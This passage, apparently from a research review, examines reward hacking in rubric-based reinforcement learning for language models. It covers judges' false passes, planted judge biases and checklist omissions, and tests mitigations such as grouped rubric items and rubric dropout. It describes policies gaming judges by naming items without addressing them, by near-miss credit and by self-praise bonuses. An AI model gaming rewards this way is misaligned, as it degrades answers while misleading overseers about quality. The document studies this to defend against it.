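| The essential one | 5% | 10% | 4% | 34% |
| Three surface items | 50% | 30% | 56% | 99% |
| Three surface items | 80% | 30% | 36% | 83% |
| Three surface items | 98% | 30% | 4% | 15% |

If the verdicts are independent, an item with weight $w$ and pass rate $p$ contributes $w^2p(1-p)$ to the variance of the total. This contribution is largest when half the answers pass. Under GRPO, an item has no effect if every answer in the group passes it or every answer fails it, as Yang and colleagues point out. The policy therefore learns mostly from the items it already satisfies about half the time, and the most important item here is not among them.

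An answer that gives the urgent warning and satisfies five other items gets a reward of 0.6. An answer that leaves out the warning but satisfies eight surface items gets 0.8, so GRPO reinforces it more strongly.

Giving the warning more weight helps only partly unless the weight is large. With a weight of 3, the two answers tie. With a weight of 4, the answer with the warning wins, but the other can tie by adding the ninth surface item. Only a weight above 9 guarantees that surface items can never make up for a missing warning. The reward is then in effect a pass/fail check on the warning, with finer grades among the answers that pass and among those that fail, much like HERO.

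The expected reward is a weighted sum of the items' pass rates, so with equal weights, raising any item's pass rate by one percentage point adds the same amount to the reward, however hard that gain was to achieve. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that training will therefore tend to target the items that are easiest to improve. In a test that required no training, the researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescored them. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, while a harmless paraphrase changed it by 1.1.

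### False verdicts on single items

The judge can also be wrong about an item. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated this problem from faults in the list. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the verdicts but took no part in training. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical items and 76% of science items, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

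Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at items that the training judge now passed but had failed at the previous check. They defined the *exploitation rate* as the weighted share of these new passes that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
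| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

New passes include any mistaken pass that comes and goes between checks, so the starting rates look high even though the judge agrees with the panel on most items. The rise during training is better evidence of hacking. Scores on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians, followed the same pattern. With the weak judge, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while with the strong judge it was still improving at the end.

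Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrongly credited items and used GPT-5.4 to describe the error in each. In 36% of them, the item asked for several things and the answer contained only some. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer never stated, and in the remaining 29% it accepted something related but different. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. The errors are mostly near misses, unlike the lone punctuation marks that fooled Lyu and colleagues' judges, so a policy could learn to get credit for an item without doing the hard part.

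Yang and colleagues found false passes on a similar scale when they trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. After 600 steps, the judge passed 88% of the items on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gold judge, rejected nearly half of those passes. GPT-4o-mini wrongly failed fewer than 3% of items.

### What the list leaves out

A policy can also actually satisfy every item and still get worse. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the checklist, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% when judging without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

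Mahmoud and colleagues blame the kinds of items that the lists contained. By weight, 90.2% of the items rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% checked that it was correct or avoided a fault. Facts that an answer should mention are much easier to list than all the ways it could mislead or ramble. Training raised the pass rate on the "contains" items from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the rate on the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

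This evidence is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge, and they trained only one policy per condition. It also doesn't separate the effect of the list's contents from the effect of how the reward combines them. A rambling answer could lose points for a quality it lacks, but rambling could also be the easiest way to collect many separate points.

### Planting an extra item

Wang and colleagues rigged judges to favour self-praise, certain words, phrases that bless the reader, or a fixed format. Each bias added a yes/no bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary rubric score. It therefore worked like one more rubric item, which the policy could earn whatever else the answer contained.

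Policies hacked the reward in six of the eight combinations of bias and dataset. How soon they did so seems to depend on how the bonus fits with the rest of the score. For the first 60 steps, before any hacking, the researchers divided the odds of finding the planted feature in successful answers by the odds of finding it in unsuccessful ones. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers.

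| Planted bonus | Training data | Odds ratio | Hacking began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Certain words | VerInstruct (instruction-following) | 1.09 | 116 |
| Fixed format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |

Self-praise, which tended to appear in poor answers, took policies the longest to exploit but did the most damage. On HealthBench, the policy trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training on the clean reward. As in the fever example, a point unrelated to quality made up for points lost elsewhere. Six runs are too few to establish the pattern firmly, and the planted bonuses don't measure how large a real judge's biases are.

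### Making groups of items hold together

If summing causes part of the damage, changing only the way the verdicts combine should repair part of it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests this with a reward that sorts the items into groups and gives credit for a group only when all its items hold:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_{k} \tilde w_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_{k} \tilde w_k}$$

Here $I_k$ is the set of items in group $k$, and $\tilde w_k$ is their combined weight. The value $q_i$ is 1 if the answer satisfies item $i$ or, when the item describes a fault, if the answer avoids that fault.

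Suppose the list about the baby's fever is split into two groups of five, with the urgent warning in the same group as the three 80% items and one of the 98% items. If verdicts are independent, raising the warning's pass rate by one percentage point adds 0.25 points to the expected reward (out of 100), while the same gain on one of the 80% items in its group adds only 0.016. Under the plain sum, each would add 0.1. But one more percentage point on a 50% item in the other group still adds 0.12, because the reward adds the two groups' scores together. The policy passes every item in the warning's group only 2.5% of the time, so in 82% of sets of eight answers, no answer does.

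The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical questions for 300 steps, with three runs per condition and no KL penalty. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the trained models on *coverage* and *appropriateness*. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed lists for each question, which resemble the lists used in training. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. On the physicians' criteria, DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched physicians' labels nearly as well as the average physician did (0.62 against 0.65 on a standard measure of agreement).

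| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical items count three times | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups that must hold together, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups, four grades each | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One rewritten group for the whole list | 36.9 | 33.5 |
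| Whole list scored at once, 1 to 10 | 36.7 | 34.9 |

The paper calls its rewritten groups *ProRubric*. Each one replaces a set of items with a short description and a condition that voids the group, such as delaying urgent care. The alternative is to score the whole list at once, which Gunjal and colleagues call *implicit aggregation*.

Training on the sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. Grouping the same items without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, and every grouped run did better than every summed run. GPT-5.6-luna, a grader from another family, also scored the grouped policies higher, by 7.9 points. Tripling the weight of critical items didn't help, which fits the fever example. If all items had started with equal weights, the noncritical items would still have supplied about 62% of the points after the tripling.

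A yes/no verdict on the whole list, four grades per group (close to the partial marks that Cole recommends) and a ten-point overall score all gave nearly the same appropriateness, so coarseness does not explain why the reward got better. Under all three, no item earns points by itself.

Grouping also didn't noticeably slow learning, at least over 300 steps, since coverage ended higher than with the sum. The exception was the version with a single group, which left about two-thirds of the sampled groups tied and had lower coverage than the other rewritten versions. In a repeat of the experiment, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps under the sum, but only to 50.3 with rewritten groups. By step 300 it had fallen to 23.8 under the sum and 35.3 with rewritten groups, so grouping slowed and limited the decline but didn't stop it.

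Length may affect appropriateness more than the paper suggests. The paper plays down its role because the shorter summed answers were no more appropriate, but those answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the original 3,000. Policies that a KL penalty kept under 5,000 characters scored between 48 and 54 for appropriateness, though some of them had learned very little. The most useful combination was rewritten groups with a moderate penalty, which kept appropriateness at 48.0 and raised coverage to 30.5. With the same penalty, the sum scored 27.9 for appropriateness and 27.7 for coverage.

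The result also depends on the subject. On a general test of focus and relevance, training on the sum lowered scores by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but raised them by 16.0 in writing. In science, rewritten groups recovered 7.5 points, while no version that kept the items separate or in their original wording recovered more than 3.2. Grouping also makes the judge's job harder, because the judge has to confirm several things at once. In Mahmoud and colleagues' data, the most common mistake, at 33% of the total, was accepting an answer with only one of two required elements.

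*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule for questions about images. It labels each item essential or additional, and the reward drops to zero if the answer fails any essential item or only partly satisfies two of them. Under this rule, the answer without the urgent warning would get zero. But if only 5% of answers include the warning, about two-thirds of groups of eight would contain no such answer, so all their rewards would be zero. The full method beat training on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average over 15 benchmarks. It also changed how the judge checks each item, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the rule.

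### Scoring a random part of the list

*Rubric Dropout* still adds up the items but changes which ones count at every step. For each prompt, it randomly drops a fraction $f$ of the items and scores all answers in the group on the rest. Yang and colleagues reason that a trick that satisfies one item, such as opening with a tidy summary, then no longer earns a reward at every step.

This tests a different explanation of the hacking, because dropout doesn't change the rate at which items make up for one another. If each item stays with probability $1-f$, the average advantage before GRPO's division is just $1-f$ times what it was. When half the fever list is missing, the answer without the warning still beats the other on average, by one item instead of two. What dropout adds is noise, with a variance of

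$$f(1-f)\sum_i w_i^2\,\delta_i^2$$

where $\delta_i$ is the answer's verdict on item $i$ minus the group's average verdict. The noise is large for an answer whose lead rests on one heavily weighted item and small for one that is slightly better on many. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition about why dropout might help, and they don't claim to have established the mechanism.

They trained three sizes of Qwen3 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested them on medical and science questions outside the training data. The table gives the gold judge's score at its peak and its average over steps 400 to 600.

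| Model and test | Peak: full list / half dropped | Steps 400–600: full list / 30% dropped / half dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, HealthBench-Hard | 31.2 / 31.5 | 28.2 / 29.2 / 30.1 |
| 4B, HealthBench-Hard | 27.9 / 28.8 | 23.2 / 23.9 / 26.2 |
| 1.7B, HealthBench-Hard | 19.8 / 19.8 | 16.3 / 18.0 / 16.3 |
| 8B, ResearchQA (science) | 67.5 / 69.8 | 50.4 / 56.8 / 57.4 |
| 4B, ResearchQA | 63.2 / 63.4 | 41.6 / 47.0 / 43.7 |
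| 1.7B, ResearchQA | 50.3 / 52.3 | 34.4 / 36.8 / 37.8 |

Dropout hardly changed a policy's best score, but it made the later decline smaller. On science questions, the 8B policy fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full list and 16.4 with half of it. Learning was no slower, since these runs all peaked near step 200. Dropping half the items changed the training judge's score on the full list by less than a point in all six settings. Dropping 60%, tested only on the 8B medical policy, left the gold score half a point below the full-list run.

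The medical gains are hard to distinguish from chance. Nearly every figure comes from a single run. When Yang and colleagues repeated the run for the 4B policy with half the items dropped, its score fell from 26.2 to 23.1, compared with 23.2 for the full list. The science results are more convincing because all six comparisons favour dropout, by 2.1 to 7.0 points.

Many lists also state the same requirement several times. If three items repeat a requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. A variant called *block dropout* groups items with similar wording and drops them as a unit, which raises the chance of losing all three to 50%. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the six settings. The largest gain, for the 4B medical policy, depends on which runs are compared, since ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher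 in the earlier pair.

Yang and colleagues also tried the opposite approach, a method called POW3R that gives extra weight to items with mixed verdicts, which already supply most of the learning signal. The gold score fell to 27.0, below the unmodified list's 28.2, and the share of false passes rose slightly. This is only a hint that concentrating the reward on such items makes hacking worse, because it comes from a single run.

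### Dividing the blame

Comparing Mahmoud and colleagues' two judges gives a rough estimate of how much damage false verdicts do. With the weak judge, training lowered overall quality, as rated without the checklist, by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science on the seven-point scale. With the strong judge, the losses were 0.95 and 0.31. Better verdicts, with the same checklists and scoring formula, therefore removed 58% of the loss in medicine and 81% in science. False verdicts could account for more of the loss than this, because the strong judge still made mistakes, but the percentages are imprecise because they come from single runs.

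The medical runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* help separate the effect of adding up items from the effect of what the lists leave out. The researchers added an item to every list that required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The table shows appropriateness, which was 54.1 before training.

| Reward | Original list | With the added item |
|---|---|---|
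| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| Rewritten groups | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| Whole list scored at once | 36.7 | 44.1 |

Of the 28.1 points lost under the sum, the added item alone restored 29% and the rewritten groups alone restored 38%. Together they restored 61%, nearly the total of their separate effects. Summing and omission therefore seem to be largely separate causes of similar size, at least in medicine. The 29% and 38% may both be somewhat too high, because the added item covers almost the same thing as the physicians' criteria and the rewritten groups also contain new failure conditions. Grouping with the original wording restored 32%.

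About two-fifths of the loss remains, and false verdicts probably explain some of it. The researchers compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a grader from the training judge's family. Before training, the related grader passed and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed the same 27.5% of the physicians' items. After training on the sum, they disagreed in this way on about 45%. By the related grader's scores, appropriateness fell by only 8.2 points instead of 28.1, so the size of the measured loss depends heavily on the grader.

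The three causes also reinforce one another. In a sum of ten items, one false pass adds a tenth of the maximum reward regardless of the rest of the answer. If the item belongs to a group that earns reward only when every item passes, a false pass earns nothing unless the judge also passes all the others.
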